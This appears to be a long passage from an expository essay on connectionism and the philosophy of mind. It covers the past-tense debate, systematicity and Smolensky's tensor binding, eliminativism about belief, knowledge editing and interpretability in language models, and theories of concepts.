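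Pinker and Prince's most damaging criticism concerned the U-shaped curve, which was supposed to be the network's great success. The share of regular verbs in the training jumped from 20% to 80% between the tenth round and the eleventh, just when the errors began. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar jump in Roger Brown's records of three children and a study of a fourth. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors started. Errors in plurals also began without such a jump. Nearly all English nouns are regular, so a child never has a vocabulary of mostly irregular plurals. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings, starting at the age of two, before he first said "foots" at three.

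Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman tried to produce U-shaped learning without a sudden increase in regular verbs. Their networks had a layer of hidden units between input and output, and learned invented verbs that followed English-like patterns. In 1991 they kept the mix of verbs constant and still found that performance on individual verbs got worse and then better, at different times for different verbs. In 1993 they let the vocabulary grow gradually. Gary Marcus objected in 1995 that the errors in the 1993 simulation still began only after an abrupt change in the training procedure. These networks showed that U-shaped learning doesn't require a sudden increase in regular verbs, but it was less clear that they had reproduced the course of a child's errors.

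Pinker and Prince also made an argument that would have applied even if the network had simulated children's learning perfectly. They sketched a simple program that guesses rules from examples, strengthens a rule each time another verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. Like the network, it would start to produce "speaked" after getting "spoke" right, once it had been given enough regular verbs. Overregularisation might therefore come from strength and competition, which a system with rules can also have. If so, the network's errors were not evidence against rules in children.

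### Words and rules

Pinker later developed a theory he named "words and rules". In this theory, people keep irregular past tenses in memory and form regular ones by a rule that adds -ed to any verb. If memory supplies a past tense, it blocks the rule. If a child fails to recall "went", the rule applies and she says "goed".

Prasada and Pinker (1993) observed in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* that irregular verbs come in families such as "sing", "ring" and "drink". Children occasionally extend a family and say "brang" or "bote". A list of separate entries wouldn't explain these families, so the memory in this theory is more than a list. This made Pinker's account of irregular verbs a lot like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, and the dispute narrowed to whether regular verbs need something more.

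Prasada and Pinker asked adults to judge past-tense forms of made-up verbs. The more a verb resembled real irregular verbs, the better people liked an irregular form such as "splung". They accepted regular forms about equally whether or not the verb resembled real regular verbs, once the experimenters allowed for how odd the verb itself sounded. The 1986 network did badly on odd-sounding verbs and gave "freezled" as the past tense of "frilg".

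The evidence from children's speech also favoured Pinker's side at first. In 1992 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past tenses from 83 children. The median rate of overregularisation was only 2.5%, while the 1986 network had favoured the wrong forms for about 20 rounds of training. Children made fewer errors on the irregular forms their parents used more often, which fits the theory that they overregularise when they fail to recall the irregular form. They also made fewer errors on verbs that sounded like other irregular verbs, but resemblance to regular verbs did not increase errors. Michael Maratsos replied in 2000 that a few very common verbs dominate such averages, and that children overregularise rarer verbs far more often.

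German offered a way to separate rules from frequency. In English, the regular ending is also by far the most common, so a network that extends the most common pattern will look as though it has the rule. German has several plural endings, and -s is among the rarest, yet speakers use it for surnames, acronyms and many borrowed words, as in *Autos*. In 1995 Marcus and colleagues found that German speakers also rated -s more highly for made-up nouns that didn't rhyme with existing ones. They concluded that -s is the default, the ending people use when they can't draw on a plural from memory, and that a network couldn't have learned this from frequency.

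That conclusion was premature, because a network can learn that a rare ending goes with unusual words. In 2000 Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa found that models that learned German plurals by similarity alone made better predictions than versions with an added default rule.

In 2002 the two sides set out their cases together in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman argued that regular and irregular verbs depend on different parts of the brain. Patients with damaged memory for words tend to have more trouble with irregular past tenses, and some patients with damaged grammar have more trouble with regular ones. McClelland and Patterson defended a single system. On their account, irregular verbs rely more on meaning and regular verbs more on sound, so damage to one kind of information can look like damage to a separate mechanism. They added that most irregular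 verbs are partly regular. "Kept" and "said", for example, end in *t* or *d* like nearly all past tenses. A network can exploit this similarity, which a strict division into memory and rule doesn't allow.

In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people prefer some regular forms to others, depending on how reliably similar verbs are regular. This counted against a single rule that ignores the sound of the verb. But a model that learned many narrow rules from examples predicted their data better than one based on analogy with stored verbs. Whether people use one system or two is therefore a separate question from whether they use rules.

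### The question returns

By the 2010s engineers were training much more capable networks to inflect words. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the past tense with an encoder-decoder, a pair of networks in which one processes the verb sound by sound and the other produces its past tense the same way. Because the encoder-decoder handles sequences directly, it does not need triples and can distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*. It inflected nearly all unseen regular verbs correctly. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that modern networks overcome most of Pinker and Prince's objections without simplifying the task.

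They were right about the objections to what the network could do, but it was less clear whether it generalised as people do. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the model many times from different random starting weights and compared its answers on made-up verbs with those of Albright and Hayes's participants. The match varied considerably between runs. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as a separate speaker, the network predicted people's answers less well than Albright and Hayes's rules from 2003.

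Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez ran the German test in 2020. They collected new plurals from German speakers, who varied a lot in their answers and used two endings more often for unusual-sounding nouns. The encoder-decoder extended the ending that speakers used most often, but it didn't reproduce the variety in their answers or the way they treated unusual-sounding nouns differently. Marcus's 1995 worry was justified for this network, though the German speakers didn't behave much like people with a single default rule.

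Xiaomeng Ma and Lingyu Gao tested transformers on the English past tense in 2022. The models' performance on regular verbs depended on how many different regular verbs they had seen, while their performance on irregular verbs depended on how often each verb appeared. Ma and Gao took this as a sign that the models had partly learned the distinction between regular and irregular verbs, but the models matched human judgments of made-up verbs only weakly.

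In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked whether a language model uses rules or analogy, by studying how adjectives become nouns in English. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("available", "availability") and those in -ish take -ness, so a rule and an analogy with known words give the same answer. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending, so the two methods can give different answers. Hofmann's group used GPT-J, whose training text is public, and fitted a rule-based model and an analogical model to the words in that text. Both models predicted GPT-J's choices on made-up adjectives equally well where the pattern was regular, but the analogical model did much better where it varied. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words had occurred in its training, while people seem to generalise from the different words they know, not from how often each one occurs.

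This is good evidence against the particular rules that Hofmann's group tested. It is weaker evidence about what goes on inside GPT-J, because the group compared GPT-J's choices with the predictions of other models and didn't trace how GPT-J made those choices. A different set of rules might have fitted better, as Albright and Hayes's did for English verbs.

### Why neither side conceded

The 1986 network disproved the claim that only a learned rule could produce "goed." The claim was about every possible system, so one counterexample was enough, even though the network's training was unlike a child's. But Pinker and Prince weren't defending that claim. In answer to questions from Stevan Harnad, they wrote that they had never said a network couldn't learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know how people do it. The network's unrealistic training schedule mattered a great deal for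 that purpose, and the network failed as an explanation.

Neither a network's failure nor its success forced anyone to give up their main idea. Connectionists could blame a failure on the sound code or the missing hidden layer, which is Duhem's problem again. They were often right, since changing those things helped. Their opponents could discount a success by saying that a powerful enough network can learn almost anything, including patterns found in no language. Pinker (1988) complained in an online posting that connectionists couldn't present their networks both as making specific predictions and as universal learning devices. The complaint applies more strongly to an encoder-decoder, which can easily learn to reverse words, than it did to the 1986 network.

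Both sides also changed their theories. Pinker proposed that irregular verbs are stored in an associative memory, while connectionists added word meanings to their models and stopped encoding words as triples of sounds. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, but thought the study of language had absorbed the main ideas behind the network, especially its attention to the statistics of what people hear.

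The two sides disagreed partly about what would count as having a rule. Suppose researchers examined an encoder-decoder and found activations that represented "the stem", whatever its sounds, and controlled what the network copied into the past tense. Connectionists could say that the network had learned to form the past tense without a built-in rule, while Pinker and Prince could say that it had learned the rule. Pinker and Prince had allowed for this in 1988 by distinguishing networks that replace rules from networks that merely carry them out. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the same distinction that year to argue against networks as models of thought in general.

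## Arguments of 1988 and 1990 that networks lack structured thoughts and separate beliefs

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that the brain is a network of neurons. But they held that thoughts are symbols built out of smaller symbols, in a "language of thought", and that the neurons merely run this language, as a chip runs a chess program. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory is a certain kind of network, nobody has ever believed anything. Both arguments rest partly on claims about what happens inside networks, and researchers can now check some of those claims.

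### Systematic thought

Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and contrasted it with knowing a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the foreign sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers of a language don't have such gaps, because they build sentences from words and phrases that can go in more than one place.

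Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, as one would expect if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. They expected the same of animals, and thought it would be strange to find one that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They cited no experiments on this, and wrote only that they were "prepared to bet".

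An older argument for structured thought relied on people's ability, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that this ability was central to the mind, noting that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it relies on short sentences that everyone understands.

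Suppose a network has one unit for the thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John. It could just as well have had only one of them. Dividing the thoughts into features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" doesn't connect them, since "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as loved" than it is to "has a handle". An engineer could make sure the network had every unit it needed, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds that can think one of these thoughts can always think the other.

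McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge as a dilemma. Connectionists must explain systematicity to have an adequate theory of thought, but if they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they don't have an alternative to the language of thought.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a symbol system needn't be systematic either. A programmer could write one in which "John" can only come first. To exclude such systems, a defender of symbols has to assume that the rules treat all names alike, and a connectionist could make a similar assumption about how a network learns. Still, connectionists needed to explain how a network could represent who loves whom.

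### Smolensky's reply

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky described a way to combine patterns of activation without losing track of their roles. He began this work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Suppose a network represents John by the activations (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). If it represented a thought by adding these patterns, the result would be (4, 3) whether John loved Mary or Mary loved John. Smolensky also gave each role a pattern. In this example, the lover could be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). To put a person in a role, he multiplied each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. He then added the resulting patterns to represent the whole thought.

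| | Activations of four units |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| John as loved | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

Multiplying each pair of activations by the lover's pattern, (1, 1), and adding the products recovers the lover in "John loves Mary". The first pair gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is John's pattern. The same steps with the loved one's pattern, (1, −1), give 6 and 2, then (3, 1), which is Mary's pattern. Here "John as lover" and "John as loved" are related because both come from John's pattern.

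A network can carry out this multiplication, which is a tensor product. The fillers can be recovered exactly as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. If a thought has more roles than that allows, the patterns interfere and accuracy declines gradually. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky showed that the sound triples in the past-tense network were already a version of this scheme, with each sound as the filler and its neighbours as the role.

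Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of the thought aren't really there. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, but no pair of units in 4, −2, 3, 1 carries John's pattern, and they argued that something absent can't cause anything. This seems too strict, because if the rest of the network can recover John's pattern from the four activations and use it in what it does next, then John's place in the thought affects behaviour.

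Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* that the parts of a symbol don't have to be next to each other, so networks like Smolensky's can have a language of thought in an unfamiliar form. This conclusion doesn't entirely suit either side. Smolensky disagreed about what it would mean, because he thought the symbols were a useful description of what a network represents, while the processing consisted of many weak constraints acting at once rather than rules applied one after another. He wrote that a network that only ran a symbol program would be as brittle as the program.

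Aydede's reading makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's thesis easier to defend but harder to test. If every network with recoverable parts counts as having a language of thought, a counterexample would have to be a systematic network with no recoverable parts.

### Teaching a network to jump twice

Smolensky designed his representations by hand. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether ordinary networks become systematic through training. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. They then trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, to produce the matching actions.

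When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all the commands built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left and look". The best network scored 1.2% on new commands that combined "jump" with other words. In another test, networks trained on shorter action sequences got at most about 21% of the longer ones right.

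This looks like the gap in knowledge that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people never have. But "jump" appeared only on its own in the training data, which gave the network no evidence that it was the same kind of word as "walk". When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead, the best score was about 90%, probably because the same action appeared in many other training commands.

English speakers know many verbs before they hear a new one, so Lake and Baroni tried giving a network comparable experience. In a 2023 *Nature* study, they first taught 25 people an invented language from 14 examples. "Lug" meant a blue circle, and "lug fep" meant three blue circles. On new phrases, people gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on 100,000 small tasks of this kind, each with different rules, so it couldn't succeed by memorising what any word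 meant. It scored about 82% on the human test and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. A version trained the same way on SCAN got fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands wrong, but it still failed completely on longer sequences.

The result refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols can't learn to recombine words systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that training made the network systematic, whereas they wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity. But if children also become systematic through practice with many words, there may be no guarantee to explain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the transformer had learned symbols with parts, because Lake and Baroni measured only its outputs.

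Later language models can do SCAN without being trained on it. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a GPT-3 model 14 worked examples and prompted it to break each command into simpler ones. It scored at least 99%, even on the longer sequences. But Zhou's group had supplied the method of breaking commands up, and a short program expanded the model's compact answers into full sequences. SCAN had also been public for four years and uses ordinary English verbs.

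A harder test keeps a problem's structure and replaces its words. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave OpenAI's o1-preview problems about stacking blocks, and it solved 97.8%. When they replaced the words in the same problems with unrelated ones, it solved 52.8%. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a leading specialised planner, but disguising the names still lowered its score, though by less than in earlier models. A system that handled only structure would do equally well with either wording. People also reason better about familiar things than about meaningless strings, so the same argument counts against pure symbol processing in people.

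### How a language model binds a name to a country

Behaviour alone can't show whether a language model has representations with parts. Chalmers illustrates why this structure matters with a model in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell which, a researcher needs to know how the model combines its concepts.

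In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how a model keeps track of which name goes with which country in a simple case. The model is given text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to output the city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt found that the activations for each name are roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector that works as a tag. The activations for each country have the same form. Alice and France get matching tags, and so do Bob and Thailand.

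To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags from other examples, then added it to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Bob's. The model then answered as though Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. When they swapped the countries' tags as well, it gave its original answers again. They found such tags in all the sufficiently large models they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

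The tags provide some of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. The same vector for Alice can go with any tag, so a model that can represent Alice in France and Bob in Thailand can also represent the reverse. This systematicity comes from reusable parts, and nobody built it in. But a shared tag records only that two things belong together, so it can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". For that, a model also needs something like Smolensky's roles.

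In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied nine models and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a long list. A conventional symbol system would retrieve the tenth name as reliably as the first. The models combine retrieval by position with other methods, including looking up a name through the thing it was paired with.

Other trained networks look more like conventional computers. In 2025, Yiwei Wu, Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as "a = 5" and "b = a" to give the value of a variable up to four steps away. It first guessed, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early lines, and finally learned to follow the chain of assignments. Interventions showed that it used its activations as addressable memory. On Aydede's view, the network acquired a language of thought through training.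 This fits the implementing side of McLaughlin's dilemma, but it also means that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong if they thought such a system had to be built in from the start.

In 2025, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts once they had enough data and units. When the networks succeeded, a linear probe could read the separate parts of the task from their activations. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's hunch that systematic behaviour and structured representations occur together, although a probe alone can't show that the networks used this information.

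### Beliefs one at a time

Fodor wanted to protect beliefs from connectionism. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked what would happen to beliefs if connectionists were right about memory. They argued only for what would follow, and didn't claim that connectionists were right.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues treated it as a theory that could turn out to be false. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. But a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. So to argue that beliefs are like phlogiston, Ramsey and colleagues had to show that nothing in a network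 is enough like a belief to be one.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that folk psychology needs beliefs to be semantically interpretable, functionally discrete and causally active. A semantically interpretable belief has a content, such as that the train will be late, and general laws about what people think and do refer to such contents. Functionally discrete beliefs can be gained or lost separately. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

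The causal condition is the most demanding. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which beliefs led to the conclusion.

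Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Sixteen input units encoded each proposition, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs" was coded as 11000011 and "fur" as 00001111. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. An output above 0.9 meant true and one below 0.1 meant false. The network learned all 16 propositions and correctly judged two new ones, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

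The network's entire memory consisted of 68 weights and five biases (constants added to a unit's total), and most of these contributed to its answer about any proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its belief about dogs' fur on a given occasion. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no single difference was the belief about fish eggs. Countless other networks could store the fact that dogs have fur without having anything else in common that a connectionist could describe. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which one can state laws, but under connectionism they would not form such a group.

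### Replies on behalf of belief

Some philosophers replied that folk psychology includes no assumptions about how the brain stores anything. This is plausible for the example of Henry's keys but less so for the Clouseau example, since the claim that he reasoned from his belief about the train, and not his belief about the hotel, is a claim about what happened inside him. Interpretationists can go further and deny that beliefs have to be separate inner states.

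Others suggested that a belief might be the characteristic pattern of activation that a sentence produced in Network A's hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21%, 75%, 73% and 12%. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence, whereas people keep their standing beliefs all the time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the lasting belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which is close to Chalmers's later proposal that standing beliefs are in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

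They also rejected the philosopher William Lycan's attempt to keep the word "belief". Lycan was willing to call almost any information-bearing inner state a belief, even if folk psychology was wrong about most of its properties. They objected that, by that standard, phlogiston exists too, and it is oxygen. Stich later came to doubt the whole method. In a 1996 book, he argued that a false theory of belief doesn't by itself show that there are no beliefs, because whether it does depends on what makes a word refer to something.

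They conceded that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone found that such networks had a hidden, discrete way of encoding propositions, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that this was likely. This concession now matters more than their other points. Dennett, among others, doubted that networks like theirs could ever store thousands of facts. Language models now store a great many, so researchers can look for the hidden encoding in networks far more capable than toy models.

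### Finding and changing a single fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to try to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they patched in activations from a normal run, one word and layer at a time, to see which made "Seattle" likely again. Over about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by about 19 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at one middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered about nine of those points.

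Meng's group then developed a method called ROME, which changes one fact in a model by adjusting one matrix of weights in a middle layer. After an edit to put, say, the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one when the prompt used the original wording, and did so for 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing.

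The edit is possible even though all the facts share the same weights. Suppose the layer receives (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, −1) for the Louvre, and an output unit has weights of 3 and 1. The unit gives 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 for the Louvre. Adding 2 to both weights makes them 5 and 3. The unit then gives 8 for the Eiffel Tower but still gives 2 for the Louvre, although both outputs depend on both weights. Real layers have thousands of inputs, and the patterns for different subjects overlap somewhat, so editing the output for one subject tends to affect the outputs for others.

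This undermines the 1990 argument's inference from shared weights to inseparable beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues looked for discreteness in individual weights and units, but it can lie in the directions along which the weights act. That doesn't show that language models have discrete beliefs, because an edit may add something that wasn't there before.

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layer that tracing identifies. In 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested this on many facts in the model GPT-J and found almost no relation between the tracing results and how well edits worked. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so a strong enough change at any of several points can override the old answer. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can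 insert a fact at a certain layer, but it is weak evidence of where the model stored it.

Editing a fact in a language model also changes few of the answers that depend on it. Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would conclude that it was in Italy. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited facts in language models, such as who leads a country, and asked questions that depended on the change, such as whom the leader is married to. The models usually gave the new fact when asked directly but did badly on the dependent questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness that year, and also found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

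An edited fact that changes nothing else meets Ramsey and colleagues' condition that beliefs be discrete, if anything too well. But folk psychology also requires a belief to help produce other beliefs, and the edited fact mostly doesn't. It behaves more like a habit of answering "Rome" than like a belief that the tower is in Rome.

Even facts that models learn in ordinary training can be like this. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name Tom Cruise as her son. Models easily reverse such facts when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem is in recalling them rather than representing them. People have a milder version of this problem when they have learned foreign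 vocabulary in only one direction.

Results from 2025 made editing look even weaker. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that earlier tests had given models part of the correct answer while the models were answering. Without this help, success fell from the reported 96.8% to 38.5%. Wei Liu and colleagues found that leading editing methods failed on simple negated questions, which suggests that the edits had linked a subject to a word without changing what the model took to be true. Further training on many documents that assume a false claim tends to implant the claim more deeply than editing does.

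Clouseau's case needs an experiment that follows a single inference as it happens. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Their tracing relied on a simplified copy of the model, so it may have missed some of what the model did. Ramsey and colleagues had said that it makes no sense to ask which stored fact a network like theirs used, but for this question the answer seems to be that the model worked through Texas and also had a shortcut. This is compatible with folk psychology, on which Clouseau might also have used both of his routes to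 a conclusion.

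## What trained networks show about theories of concepts

When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active along the way. Whether the model was using a concept of Texas depends on what a concept is. Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who believes that the butler is lying has a concept of a butler, and uses the same concept when hoping that the butler will confess.

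According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be mental representations. Some philosophers hold that concepts are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract meanings that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. Only the first view predicts anything about a network's activations, and its supporters disagree about what those representations are like.

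### What each theory predicts

The oldest theory is that a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that a definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The usual example is "bachelor", which combines "unmarried" and "man". A network with this concept would represent bachelors by activations that include its representations of "unmarried" and "man", and would apply the concept only when both conditions held. Wittgenstein pointed out that many words, such as "game", seem to have no definition of this kind.

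In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people are slower and less accurate at classifying unusual members of a category, such as penguins among birds. She proposed that people compare things with a prototype, a summary of the properties that members usually have. If a network represents concepts this way, its activations for robins should lie closer to a central pattern for birds than its activations for penguins do.

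Other psychologists proposed that people store particular examples, or exemplars. Suppose someone remembers a small metal spoon and a large wooden one. Their average is a medium-sized spoon that is half metal and half wood, and a small wooden spoon is as close to it as a large wooden one. But only the large wooden spoon matches a stored example. In 1988 Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found that people rate large wooden spoons as more typical than small wooden ones, but small metal spoons as more typical than large metal ones. Stored examples explain this pattern, while a single average doesn't. A network that worked this way would keep traces of individual examples and compare new things with them.

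The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors holds that a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and size. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he proposed that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. On this theory, distances between a network's activations should correspond to real differences between things.

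Fodor thought that concepts such as "doorknob" had no structure. On his view, a state is the concept of a doorknob because of its causal connection with doorknobs, whatever else the thinker believes about them. This predicts little about a network, except that some state stands for doorknobs and can recur in different thoughts. His theory allows that state to be closer to the one for umbrellas than to the one for door handles.

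These theories conflict less than they seem to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the concept of a bird, which is the representation that refers to birds, from the information a thinker uses to recognise birds and reason about them. Prototypes and exemplars are part of that information, and people seem to sometimes use one and sometimes the other. Fodor's atomism is about the representation itself, so finding a prototype in a network would not refute it.

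### Locke's triangle

Empiricists such as John Locke held that we form general ideas from experience by abstraction. Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume thought we reason about triangles by letting particular ones stand for the rest. Hume couldn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, and attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

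In 2018 Buckner argued in *Empiricism without Magic* that deep convolutional networks, then the leading design for recognising images, show how abstraction can work. A chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from behind, so a network has to disregard differences in position, size and angle. Convolutional networks do this by alternating two operations, filtering and pooling.

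A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. Take a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 and a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, and the 8 marks an edge. If the edge is one pixel further left, the results are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. Pooling keeps only the largest result in a neighbourhood, which is 8 in both cases, so the next layer's input shows that there is an edge in the neighbourhood but not exactly where. Pooling over filters for edges at different angles discards the angle in the same way. Later layers repeat the filtering and pooling, which combines edges into corners and corners into shapes.

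After enough layers, a network's representation of a cat seen from the front can be closer to its representation of a cat seen from behind than to that of a dog seen from the front. Buckner suggests that Locke's general triangle is a region in the space these layers produce, not a picture. The region covers triangles of every shape but does not have any of those shapes.

By 2018 such networks were labelling chairs in cluttered photographs with an accuracy of 50–70%. Nobody had given them a definition of a chair, so they are good evidence that a system can sort chairs from other things without one. But the networks that classified a cat by its elephant skin showed that a network may not abstract the same things from its examples as people do. Buckner also doubted that filtering and pooling alone could produce ideas such as number or valid argument, and he didn't credit the networks with concepts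 in the full sense, which have objective standards of correctness.

To answer Hume's question, Buckner pointed to networks that run similar operations in reverse and generate pictures of new chairs from many angles. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later book, objects that generating pictures doesn't solve the problem Fodor had raised for Hume, which was how past experience of bells followed by food makes the thought of a bell bring up the thought of food. A network that turns the category "bell" into a picture of a bell doesn't explain this. The objection is right about picture generators, but training in general does suggest an answer to Fodor. Past pairings change the weights, and the weights determine what comes next. Hume couldn't have given that answer, because he had only ideas to work with and weights aren't ideas.

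### The nativist reply

Nativists, who think that much of the mind's structure is innate, can reply that engineers built the abstraction into these networks. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar point about DeepMind's Go programs, which the company had said started from a blank slate. He treated cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost none of the first three. But DeepMind's programmers had supplied the rules of Go, a method of searching through moves, and convolution, which lets a network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) cites a 1989 experiment in which Yann LeCun's networks read digits more accurately with convolution than without it.

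Buckner accepts that filtering and pooling are built in. He thinks the modern dispute is about whether we get our categories mostly from mechanisms for particular subjects or from general ones. Filtering and pooling work for chairs, cats and positions in Go, and contain no information about what a chair is. If he is right about the dispute, they count as general mechanisms, and Marcus's point doesn't refute him.

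Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, explains why a network needs some built-in bias. In his example, a greyscale photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are far more possible images than atoms in the universe. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a network must be disposed to treat some images as alike. Poldrack argues that convolutional networks succeed because their dispositions match the structure of the physical world.

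Engineers have tested how much of this bias they need to supply. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images divided into patches. These models have much less built-in information about how images are laid out than convolutional networks do. They did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but as well or better after training on up to 300 million. Experience can therefore replace much of what convolution provides, though this doesn't show whether children rely on experience or on built-in structure.

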